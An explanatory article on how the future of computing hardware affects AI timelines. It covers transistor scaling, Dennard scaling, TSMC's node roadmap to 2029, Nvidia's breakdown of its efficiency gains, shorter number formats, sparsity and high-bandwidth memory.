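# Smaller transistors or new kinds of hardware: how the path of computing shapes AI timelines

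## Computing power, its price and its energy

Computing power is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train a modern AI system by having computers adjust an enormous set of internal numbers, step by step, until the system's outputs improve. Each answer from the trained system takes additional arithmetic. How much arithmetic a developer can pay for depends on the price of the hardware and the electricity it uses. Engineers have been reducing both the price and the energy per operation for about eighty years.

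AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, often depend on an assumption, stated or not, about how fast computation will get cheaper. For decades, the main reason to expect cheaper computation was that manufacturers kept making transistors smaller. They cannot do so indefinitely, so the forecasts come to depend on how much progress can come from other improvements to conventional chips or from hardware that works on different principles.

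### Transistors, logic gates and process nodes

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Current flows through silicon between two terminals, the source and the drain, and the voltage on a third terminal, the gate, turns the flow on or off. NMOS transistors conduct when the gate voltage is high, and PMOS transistors conduct when it is low. CMOS, the technology used in nearly all chips today, combines these two complementary types.

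A logic gate (not to be confused with the gate of a transistor) is a small circuit that computes a simple function of its inputs. A NAND gate with two inputs, for example, uses four transistors and outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Two PMOS transistors in parallel connect the output to the power supply, and two NMOS transistors in series connect it to ground. Only one of these connections conducts for any given inputs, so almost no current flows from supply to ground when the gate isn't switching. Engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates, including the multipliers that AI needs.

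An accelerator is a chip that does huge numbers of AI calculations at once, mostly multiplications and additions. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, with a name such as "5 nm" or "2 nm". The name used to be a measurement. Samuel Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that the length of the transistor's gate and half the spacing of the metal wires were for a long time about the same number, which gave the node its name. Each generation cut that number by about 30%, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and twice as many fitted on a chip.

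The two lengths diverged in the mid-1990s. Transistors of the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates. Intel's "22 nm" transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates, a wire half-pitch of 40 nm and silicon fins 8 nm wide, and no important feature of the chip measured 22 nm. EDACafe (2020) quotes a complaint from the engineers who write the industry's roadmap, the IRDS, that the "5 nm" chips then on sale belonged to an 18 nm generation under the old definition. The names also differ between manufacturers, and WikiChip lists Intel's 10 nm as comparable to other firms' 7 nm.

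Extrapolating from node names will overestimate how much transistors shrink. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes nearly all leading AI chips, started volume production of its "2 nm" node in 2025. If node names were actual lengths, going from "5 nm" to "2.1 nm" would reduce a transistor's area almost sixfold. A better estimate of the minimum area is the spacing between gates multiplied by the spacing between wires. The roadmap gave these spacings as 48 nm and 36 nm for "5 nm", and its 2021 edition projected 45 nm and 20 nm for "2.1 nm", which reduces the area by a factor of only 1.9.

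### Four measures of computing

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip now commonly used as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could perform in about two hours at its theoretical peak.

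These are peak figures, and real programs run slower, often because chips wait for data from memory or from each other. This gap can make FLOP/s a misleading measure of trends. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Price-performance is the computing performance that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI puts the average for AI chips sold at the end of 2025 at about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, a unit that multiplies each operation by the number of bits it handles. Dividing by 16 gives roughly 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16-bit precision. The average has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 after inflation. It barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Price-performance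 depends on profit margins as well as engineering. Google's TPU v6e appears to deliver about 2.5 times as much per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Google gets its chips at close to manufacturing cost, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin.

Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule. A watt is a joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt and FLOP per joule are the same quantity. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the H100 reaches up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 16 bits, and Meta's MTIA chip up to 2.1 × 10¹². Growth of 40% a year means a doubling about every two years. Epoch's newer overview also gives 40%, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be 29% a year. In its example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 is three times as efficient as the A100 of 2020, which is growth of 32% a year. A range of 30 to 40% is probably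 as precise as these figures allow.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the FLOP, effective compute triples on the same chips. The gain is hard to measure directly, but prices give a rough idea of its size. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with leading language models has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Hardware that improves by a factor of 1.5 a year explains only a small part of that. The remaining factor of about 3 to 7 a year comes from better algorithms, smaller models and price competition.

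### Moore's law and Koomey's law

Both "laws" are observations about trends, and nothing in physics requires either to continue.

Gordon Moore observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, up to the point where defects ruin too many chips. At any time, therefore, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He was then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild and had five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

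The forecast held up well. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years, which is what people now usually mean by Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2020 the number of transistors on a chip grew about 15-million-fold, or one doubling every 2.1 years. Growth was this regular partly because the industry adopted the trend as a target and planned its research to meet it. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) point out in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that Moore never made the popular claim that computing performance doubles every 18 months.

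Koomey's law, from the same paper, describes the energy efficiency of computing. For each computer with usable data, Koomey and his co-authors divided the number of computations it could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. From 1946 to 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Jonathan Koomey later reported that the doubling time after 2000 was 2.6 years. He attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the regular fall in power per transistor as transistors shrank. Over a decade, the faster rate multiplies efficiency by about 80 and the slower one by about 14, so a forecaster who used the faster rate after 2000 would have greatly overestimated the gains.

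### Three sources of hardware progress

The end of Moore's law would not necessarily mean that computers stop improving, because hardware has improved in three distinct ways.

One is miniaturisation: making transistors and wires smaller, so that more fit on a chip and each uses less energy.

Engineers can also improve conventional hardware, meaning CMOS chips that erase information as they compute, in other ways. They can make the chip larger, stack layers of transistors, bring memory closer, add circuits for one particular kind of arithmetic, or represent numbers with fewer bits. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Epoch AI found that the raw number of operations per second on GPUs rose by about 20% a year, with further gains from shorter number formats and tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks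 of numbers at once).

The last is exotic hardware, which does not use conventional CMOS logic. Reversible circuits avoid erasing information and are designed to recover the energy of each signal. Superconducting circuits use metals that have no electrical resistance when very cold. Other designs compute with continuous voltages, light or quantum states.

In 1975 Moore attributed the roughly 65,000-fold growth in chip complexity since 1959 to three sources. Larger chips gave a factor of 20, finer lines a factor of 32, and what he called circuit and device cleverness, mainly wasting less of the chip's surface, a factor of about 100. Measured in doublings, finer lines gave five of the sixteen, less than a third of the growth, even when miniaturisation was progressing fast. Moore predicted a slowdown because the cleverness was running out (he allowed it one more factor of four), while he saw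 no obstacle to finer lines for years to come. The present situation is closer to the reverse, with finer lines harder to achieve and more room for gains from design.

Today's node names further blur the line between smaller transistors and new kinds of hardware, because a new node can bring improvements that have little to do with size. TSMC's A16, due in 2026, moves the power supply lines to the back of the chip. TSMC aims for it to be 8–10% faster or use 15–20% less power than an enhanced version of its 2 nm process, with at most 10% more density.

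Computing has changed its basic hardware before, when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. The first dozen years of Koomey's data contain mostly vacuum-tube machines, whose efficiency doubled every 1.35 years with no transistors to shrink. When transistor computers reached the market in large numbers, between 1959 and 1961, the most power-hungry computers on sale used about 100 times as much power as the least power-hungry. Advocates of exotic hardware hope for a similar jump, but a rival to CMOS would face stronger competition than transistors did. The electronic computer was then only about fifteen years old, so transistors had few existing machines and little software to displace, whereas a rival to CMOS has to compete with decades of investment in chip designs, factories and programs.

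### Why the source of progress affects dates

An AI capability becomes feasible when developers can afford the computation it needs and can power the machines that do it. Suppose a capability needs 100 times as much computation as a developer can buy today, and budgets and algorithms stay the same. If price-performance grows by 49% a year, the wait is between 11 and 12 years. If it grows by 30% a year, the wait is between 17 and 18 years. A new technology could instead bring no benefit for a decade and then a large improvement.

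In practice, budgets have grown. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an Epoch estimate that better chips account for only about 27% of the growth in training computation, with the rest coming from more chips and longer training runs. Better hardware will account for a larger share of the growth if spending can no longer rise so fast.

Money and electricity each set a ceiling on the computation that a project can do:

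> FLOP = dollars × FLOP per dollar
>
> FLOP = watts × seconds × FLOP per joule

Budget and electricity supply both limit how much computing power a developer can use, and the lower limit applies. A developer with $10 billion to spend on H100s at their 2025 price of $26,000 could buy about 385,000 chips. At peak speed, they could perform 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days and would draw about 270 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the site can supply only 100 megawatts, the total drops to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The developer could fill that site with chips for $3.6 billion, and spending the other $6.4 billion on more H100s would add no computing power.

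Energy is only a small part of the cost of computation, as Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity for an H100 costs about $1,700, a fifteenth of the chip's price. The difficulty is getting enough generating capacity and grid connections in one place on time. Developers have managed this so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024.

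The price-performance and energy efficiency of conventional chips have improved at similar rates, so a dollar's worth of AI chips draws about as many watts as it used to. With new kinds of hardware, the two could improve at different rates. Reversible circuits, for instance, save energy by switching slowly, so a buyer needs more of them to get the same speed.

A hypothetical chip might have ten times the H100's energy efficiency but only a fifth of its performance per dollar. At the 100-megawatt site, $10 billion of these chips would perform 0.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, little more than half of what the H100s would perform there. The new chips would perform more than the H100s only if the budget exceeded about $18 billion.

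## How smaller transistors improve computing

Every signal on a conventional chip is a small amount of electric charge. A smaller transistor saves energy mainly because it needs less charge to switch. How much it saves depends heavily on the supply voltage. Manufacturers lowered the voltage with each generation until about 2005, but since then they have hardly been able to lower it.

### The energy of a switching cycle

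The gate of a transistor and the wire leading to it act as a capacitor, which stores charge in proportion to voltage. To change a signal from 0 to 1, the power supply has to charge this capacitance, C, to the supply voltage, V. A charge of CV flows from a supply at voltage V, so the supply delivers an energy of CV². Half of that energy ends up stored in the capacitance, and the other half heats the transistors and wires that carry the current. When the signal returns to 0, the stored half drains to ground and becomes heat too. A full cycle therefore costs

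> energy per cycle = C × V²

In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculated that a state-of-the-art transistor has a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads (64 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads) and a switching energy of 30–50 attojoules. The lower energy corresponds to a supply voltage of about 0.7 volts.

A useful calculation takes far more energy than one switching event. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total takes 0.1–5 picojoules in the logic alone, according to the same paper, and a picojoule is a million attojoules. The calculation involves thousands of switching events, and the circuit also has to charge the wires between transistors. The H100 uses about 1.4 picojoules for the same two operations at its peak efficiency.

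Wires account for up to half of a chip's energy use, according to Mamaluy and colleagues. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives a range of 30–60% for wires and repeaters, which are extra gates that refresh a signal on its way across the chip. Thinner wires also have more electrical resistance, which slows the signal. Shrinking the transistors therefore brings its full benefit only if the wires get shorter and don't become too slow.

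### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers divide a transistor's voltage and all its dimensions by the same factor k.

The capacitance of two parallel plates is proportional to their area divided by the distance between them. The area of the gate falls by a factor of k² and the insulator under it gets thinner by a factor of k, so the capacitance C falls by a factor of k. The square of the voltage falls by a factor of k², so the energy per cycle, which is proportional to CV², falls by a factor of k³.

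The transistor also gets faster. Voltage and distance shrink by the same factor, so the electric fields inside it don't change and electrons move as fast as before. The current falls by a factor of k because the transistor is narrower, but the charge needed to switch the next gate, CV, falls by a factor of k². Switching therefore takes 1/k as long, and designers can raise the clock frequency by a factor of k.

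Power is energy per cycle multiplied by cycles per second, so each transistor uses 1/k² as much power. A given area holds k² times as many transistors, so its total power stays the same. The chip can therefore have more transistors and a faster clock without getting hotter.

If the voltage stays fixed, C still falls by k but V² doesn't fall at all:

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
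|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × k² | × k² |
| Energy per cycle | ÷ k³ | ÷ k |
| Power per unit area, same clock | ÷ k | × k |
| Power per unit area, clock × k | unchanged | × k² |

If each generation cuts lengths by the traditional 30%, five generations of Dennard scaling reduce the energy per cycle by a factor of about 210. If the voltage stays fixed, five generations reduce it only by a factor of 6, and the power density rises sixfold even at the same clock frequency.

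According to Markov, Dennard scaling broke down around 2004. That year Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because the heat would have required awkward cooling. The industry's roadmap had predicted 10 GHz processors for the 45 nm node, but the real ones ran at 3–4 GHz. Instead of raising clock speeds, manufacturers put several slower cores on each chip. They also accepted hotter chips. Markov gave 0.1–100 watts as the range for integrated circuits in 2014, and an AI accelerator now draws at least ten times the top of that range.

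### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is off still leaks. Between the source and the drain there is an energy barrier, and the gate voltage raises or lowers it. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, so a few of them always get over the barrier, and their number falls exponentially with its height. Cutting the current tenfold takes a change in gate voltage of at least

> (kT/q) × ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts at room temperature

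where k is now Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. No choice of dimensions or insulator gets an ordinary transistor below this floor, because it comes from the thermal energy of the electrons.

The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on properly. Below the threshold, the current ideally falls tenfold for every 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage. With a threshold of 300 millivolts, the current at zero gate voltage is therefore 100,000 times smaller than at the threshold. Two generations of Dennard scaling would halve the threshold to 150 millivolts, and the leakage would rise about 300-fold. On a chip with tens of billions of transistors, that leakage soon uses more power than the lower voltage saves.

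Designers could lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage, but less current would then flow when the transistor is on, and the circuit would slow down. Markov notes that simple circuits work at about 200 millivolts, and CV² is about 12 times smaller at that voltage than at 0.7 volts. So the supply voltage has not reached a hard physical minimum. But buyers would need many more of these very slow chips to do the same work, which isn't worthwhile while chips cost far more than their electricity.

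Current also leaked through the gate insulator. Dennard scaling requires the insulator to get thinner by a factor of k with each generation, and Markov puts it at 0.5 nm for the 22 nm node, which is a few atoms thick. Electrons tunnel through a layer that thin, and a few missing atoms can change how a transistor behaves. Manufacturers switched to materials that give the same capacitance with a thicker layer, which solved much of the tunnelling problem but did not change the 60-millivolt floor.

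Mamaluy and colleagues also write that voltage scaling has effectively ended, but that the energy per switch still falls with each node because gate capacitance falls.

### What kept density rising

In older planar transistors, the gate controls the channel, the strip of silicon between source and drain, only from above. When source and drain are very close together, the drain voltage also lowers the barrier, and current leaks along paths far from the gate. Short planar transistors therefore need well over 60 millivolts of gate voltage to change the current tenfold.

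**FinFETs** fix this by standing the channel up as a thin fin, with the gate around three sides of it. Markov lists less leakage, less variation between transistors and a thicker insulator among the benefits. Designers use several fins when they need more current. Intel brought FinFETs to market with its 22 nm chips, and TSMC used them from its 16 nm generation onwards, as TechSpot notes.

**Gate-all-around nanosheets** replace the fin with a stack of flat silicon sheets, each surrounded by the gate. This gives the gate still more control and reduces leakage, according to SemiWiki, so manufacturers can shorten the channel further. Designers can also vary the width of the sheets, whereas in a FinFET they can only change the number of fins. TSMC's 2 nm node, N2, is its first to use nanosheets.

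**Backside power delivery** moves a chip's power lines to the back, where they can be thicker and lose less voltage. This also leaves more room for signal wires on the front. In older designs, power and signals share the same crowded layers of wiring. A chip that draws 1,000 watts at 0.75 volts takes in more than 1,300 amps, and some voltage is lost as that current passes through the wires. If the loss is 5%, the designer has to supply 5% more voltage, which raises CV² by about 10%.

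AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* distinguishes three versions of backside power delivery, from the Belgian research centre imec, Intel and TSMC. Intel already ships it on its 18A node, according to Sean's newsletter article *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (2026). It suits large, power-hungry chips best. TSMC's chairman C.C. Wei said that some AI accelerators may use it, while phones such as the iPhone do not, according to 聯合新聞網's October 2026 report *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍*.

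Researchers expect **stacked transistors**, or complementary FETs, to follow nanosheets. The NMOS transistor of a logic gate sits on top of the PMOS one, so the pair takes up little more area than a single transistor. Neither transistor gets smaller, so most of the benefit comes from higher density and shorter wires, but the heat per unit of area becomes harder to remove. None of TSMC's announced nodes up to 2029 uses this design.

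**High-numerical-aperture EUV lithography** prints finer patterns without changing the transistor itself. Chipmakers print patterns with light, and the classical limit on the smallest feature is about half the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus. For 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.4, the limit is 69 nm. Manufacturers got far below that by distorting the mask to cancel the blur and by splitting one pattern over several exposures. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 lowers the limit from about 20 nm to 12 nm. The main benefit is fewer exposures per layer. TSMC seems to consider the new machines optional for now, since it has no plans to use them for any node through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*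 (2026).

### TSMC's roadmap to 2029

According to TSMC's annual report, the 3 nm family was in its fourth year when N2 went into volume production in 2025. The next full node, A14 (14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm), is due in 2028, so full nodes now arrive about three years apart.

The gains in the table below are TSMC's own claims. The N2 figures come from a report by the journalist Chang, the A14 figures from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the N2U figures from TSMC's symposium announcement (2026). N3E is a version of the 3 nm node, and N2P and N2U are enhanced versions of N2. A customer can get the full increase in speed or the full reduction in power, but not both.

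| Node | Compared with | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Density | Volume production | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | +10–15% | −25–30% | over +15% | late 2025 | Chang |
| A16 (N2P with backside power) | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | up to +10% | around the end of 2026 | TSMC for the gains |
| N2U | N2P | +3–4% | −8–10% | +2–3% | 2028 | TSMC |
| A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | close to +20% | 2028 | TSMC |

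Two variants of A14 follow in 2029. A13 is a slightly shrunken version that saves 6% of the area, and A12 adds backside power.

Tom's Hardware reported in April that A16 had slipped to 2027, while TSMC's page still lists the process as ready for production in 2026. Both may be right, since IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图*, a Chinese news report of November 2026, predicts that volume production will start around the end of the year and the first chips will appear about a year later. The report names Nvidia's Feynman GPUs as the first product.

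At the end of 2026, the most advanced nodes in volume production are TSMC's N2 family and Intel's 18A. They are still a small part of the market. N2 contributed 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 30% for the 3 nm family and 33% for 5 nm. Its share rose to 8% in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double from 2026 to 2027.

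The pace for the rest of the decade is probably already settled. On the July call, Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the factories and reach high volume.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) gives more detailed figures for A14 from a November 2026 workshop: 23% more logic density than N2P and 23% less power at equal speed. If the density gain came from shrinking every length equally, lengths would fall by about 10%, and so would CV² at a fixed voltage. More than half of the claimed power saving must therefore come from something other than smaller dimensions, such as better control of the channel, slightly lower voltages or better circuit layouts.

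In another comparison from the workshop, TSMC puts A14's energy efficiency at 1.5 times that of plain N2P when designers use its newest library of logic cells. These cells let designers place fast transistors only where timing is critical and use narrower nanosheets, which consume less power, elsewhere. N2U with the same kind of library reaches 1.23 times, although its logic is only 2% denser than N2P's. So about half of the improvement requires almost no miniaturisation.

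### Memory cells

AI chips also need fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. They use SRAM, which normally stores each bit in six transistors. Four form a loop that holds the value, and two connect the loop to the rest of the chip. SRAM cells have shrunk much more slowly than logic, partly because engineers had already packed them about as tightly as the manufacturing rules allow. The transistors in the loop also have to match closely, because a badly matched cell can lose its bit when the voltage is low, and random differences between transistors grow as they get smaller.

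According to TSMC slides reported in Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, SRAM density increases by 6% from the 5 nm node to N3E and by 11% from N3E to N2. A14 is supposed to add another 28%. Together, these gains would fit about 50% more memory into the same area in 2028 than in 2020, when 5 nm chips went on sale. Under classical scaling, a single generation would have doubled the density.

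Even at A14's density of about 48 megabits per square millimetre, a gigabyte of SRAM would cover roughly 170 mm², a fifth of the largest chip that manufacturers can print in one piece. A large language model needs hundreds of gigabytes, so most of its data has to stay in separate memory chips. The planned increase in SRAM density at A14 would ease the problem, but TSMC has not yet shown it in a product.

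### Wafer prices and the cost of a transistor

Denser chips made each component cheaper in Moore's day, but whether they still do depends on the price of wafers, the round slices of silicon that chips are made on. The cost of a transistor is the price of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new node increases density by 15% but its wafers cost over 15% more, each transistor costs more, unless a larger share of the chips works.

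TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so the public evidence is indirect. The Chinese tech news site IT之家 mentions that they are expected to rise by up to 20% in 2027. A 20% rise would cancel nearly all of the saving per transistor from the higher density of a node like A14.

However, prices aren't the same as manufacturing costs. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so customers paid about three times what production cost. Because demand for AI chips is so strong, higher prices may be due more to scarcity than to the difficulty of making smaller transistors.

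Some evidence suggests that N2 itself is expensive to make, at least at first. TSMC expected N2 to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. For a node with about 8% of wafer revenue, that implies a margin some 40 to 50 points below the rest of the business. This gap should narrow, because new factories start with high costs and low output. The early gap doesn't show whether N2 transistors will eventually be cheaper than those of the 3 nm family.

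The price of a wafer matters less for AI accelerators than for cheaper chips. If a wafer costs $25,000 and holds 60 large chips, half of them defective, each working chip costs about $830, or 3% of the $26,000 that an H100 sold for in 2025. Doubling the wafer price would raise the manufacturer's cost by another 3% of the selling price. Memory, packaging and above all profit margins affect the buyer's price more.

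### What one new node gives an AI chip

According to TSMC's July figures, an accelerator moved from the N2 process to A14 would have about 20% more transistors if its size, number formats and packaging stayed the same. At the same clock frequency, it could do 20% more work while drawing 10–16% less total power, because each transistor would use 25–30% less. Its energy efficiency would rise by a factor of 1.33 to 1.43. If the designer used the speed gain instead, the chip could do 32–38% more work for 20% more power, but its efficiency would improve by only 10–15%.

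These calculations assume that the whole chip improves as much as TSMC's test circuits do. But some of an accelerator's power goes to external memory and links with other chips, which a new logic node doesn't improve. If logic takes 70% of the power, the best case shrinks to a factor of 1.21 to 1.27.

Even the full gain of 1.33 to 1.43 times, spread over the three years between nodes, is only 10–13% a year, while the efficiency of leading AI chips has been growing by 30–40% a year. TSMC's most favourable long-range claim is a 2.3-fold gain for logic cells between N3P, which entered production in late 2024, and A12 in 2029. That is about 18% a year, and Hardwareluxx notes that it includes improvements in design as well as manufacturing.

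A tenfold gain in energy efficiency takes 19 to 24 years at an improvement rate of 10–13% a year, but only seven to nine years at the recent pace of AI chips.

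## How conventional chips improve without smaller transistors

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown about three times as fast as new process nodes alone would explain. Most of the difference comes from doing more arithmetic with each instruction and using fewer bits for each number. Designers have also put more silicon and faster memory into each package.

### NVIDIA's breakdown of its gains

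In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, NVIDIA's chief scientist Dally (2024) broke down twelve years of the company's progress. The K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion operations per second and the B200 of 2024 performs 20,000 trillion, about 5,000 times as many. An earlier version, in Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), ends with the H100.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
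|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | × 16 | × 32 |
| Complex instructions | × 12.5 | × 12.5 |
| Process technology | × 2.5 | × 3 |
| Sparsity | × 2 | × 2 |
| Larger die | none | × 2 |
| Product | × 1,000 | × 4,800 |

Process technology contributed a factor of 3, or fewer than two of the twelve doublings. Over twelve years, that is about 10% a year, close to what TSMC promises for its next full node. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, pointed out that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by a factor of slightly less than 3, even though the node names fell from 28 nm to 4 nm, a factor of 7.

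In the latest step, from the H100 to the B200, performance rose fivefold. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 2, a second die another factor of 2, and the manufacturing process a factor of 1.2. Complex instructions and sparsity did not add to the gain.

These are NVIDIA's own figures. The 5,000-fold gain compares 32-bit operations on the old chip with 4-bit operations on the new one, and it includes multiplications that the new chip skips. If skipped multiplications are excluded, the B200 should reach about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly 630 times the K20X's speed.

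The breakdown probably understates what smaller transistors contributed. Dally measured the process gain by performance per watt, which leaves out density. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion. Designers needed many of those extra transistors to build the new arithmetic circuits, so part of the gain listed under instructions and number formats also depended on smaller transistors.

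Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold, less than speed, because each chip now draws about four times as much power. Without the factors for number formats and sparsity, the efficiency gain is about 20-fold, or 28% a year, just below the 30–40% range for AI chips.

### Matrix units

A processor uses energy to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers it applies to. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules on a GPU, using figures for a 45 nm process. One 16-bit multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a total, takes 1.5 picojoules. If every multiply-add needs its own instruction, 95% of the energy goes to overhead.

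In 2017 NVIDIA added an instruction that multiplies two 4 × 4 blocks of numbers, which takes 64 multiply-adds. It runs on matrix units that NVIDIA calls "tensor cores". The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30 picojoules, so the energy per multiply-add falls from 31.5 to about 2.2 picojoules. That is a 14-fold saving, close to the 12.5 in the table.

Little of this gain remains, because overhead on NVIDIA's current GPUs is about 11%, and removing all of it would improve efficiency by only about an eighth. Designers could also build circuits for a single AI model, but developers keep changing their models. Dally gives the example of DeepSeek V3, which handled long inputs in a new way that an overly specialised chip could not have run well.

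### Shorter number formats

A circuit multiplies two numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the multiplier's energy to about a quarter, while the energy for moving the numbers only halves. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, so Dally's factor of 32 lies between the 8 that would result if everything scaled like data movement and the 64 if everything scaled like multiplication.

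Four bits can represent only 16 different values. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, makes better use of them in two ways:

- Each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so the 16 values can fit the range of that small group. This adds half a bit per number, which makes the format 4.5 bits long in practice.
- The values don't have to cover the rare extreme numbers. Clipping those numbers causes some error, but it leaves more of the 16 values for the range near zero, where most numbers lie. With the best cut-off, Dally claims, four bits are almost as accurate as six.

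Only two more halvings are possible before each number has a single bit. With the same scale factors, a 1-bit format would take 1.5 bits per number, a third as many as NVFP4. Dally expects future formats to use well under four bits and mentions codes that average less than one bit per number, but he concedes that the easy steps are over.

Not every calculation can use the shortest number format. In the worked example in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a language model stores its weights (the numbers adjusted in training) in 4 bits but uses 8 bits for its attention calculations, which relate the parts of a text to each other.

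### Sparsity

Many weights in a neural network are close to zero, and developers can remove them with little loss of accuracy. But the remaining weights are scattered irregularly, and fast hardware needs regular patterns. One of NVIDIA's research chips multiplied only the non-zero numbers but used too much energy putting the results in the right places.

NVIDIA's GPUs since 2020 have instead used a fixed pattern in which at most two of every four weights can be nonzero. Developers set the others to zero, retrain the model to recover lost accuracy, and store the remaining weights with their positions. The chip then skips half of the multiplications.

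The gain is at most a factor of 2, and developers get it only if their model tolerates the pattern. Skipping more would require models that still work with fewer weights, or circuits that handle irregular patterns efficiently.

Dally predicted in 2024 that improvements in number formats, sparsity and data movement would together bring a further tenfold gain in efficiency. That would sustain the recent pace of improvement in AI chips for seven to nine years. A research chip from his company partly supports the estimate. Made on a 5 nm process, it reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about five times the B200's peak efficiency. But it measured only 0.153 mm² and ran at 0.46 volts, a voltage at which circuits are slow. A product would also use energy for external memory and networking.

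### Larger packages

Lithography machines can print chips no larger than about 850 mm². NVIDIA's B200 gets past this limit by joining two chips of nearly that size with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, so software can treat them as one GPU. Dally admits that the company "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting the pair as a single chip.

Two dies do twice the work of one, with twice the silicon and roughly twice the power. The benefit of packaging them together is that a signal between neighbouring dies takes less energy and time than one between separate packages. Larger packages therefore raise performance per chip much more than performance per dollar or per joule.

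Heat and manufacturing losses limit the size of a package. A package with two logic dies and eight memory stacks has ten expensive parts. If each part is attached successfully 99% of the time, about 10% of packages fail, and the manufacturer may lose all the good parts in them. With 40 parts, about a third would fail.

### High-bandwidth memory

Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. In the 45 nm figures Dally uses, reading a 32-bit number takes about 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits, 50 from a memory spread across the chip, and roughly 500 from outside the chip.

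High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the time and energy needed to move data between the processor and separate memory chips. Manufacturers stack the memory chips and place the stacks beside the processor, connecting them to it with thousands of short wires. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM and can read from it at 8 terabytes per second.

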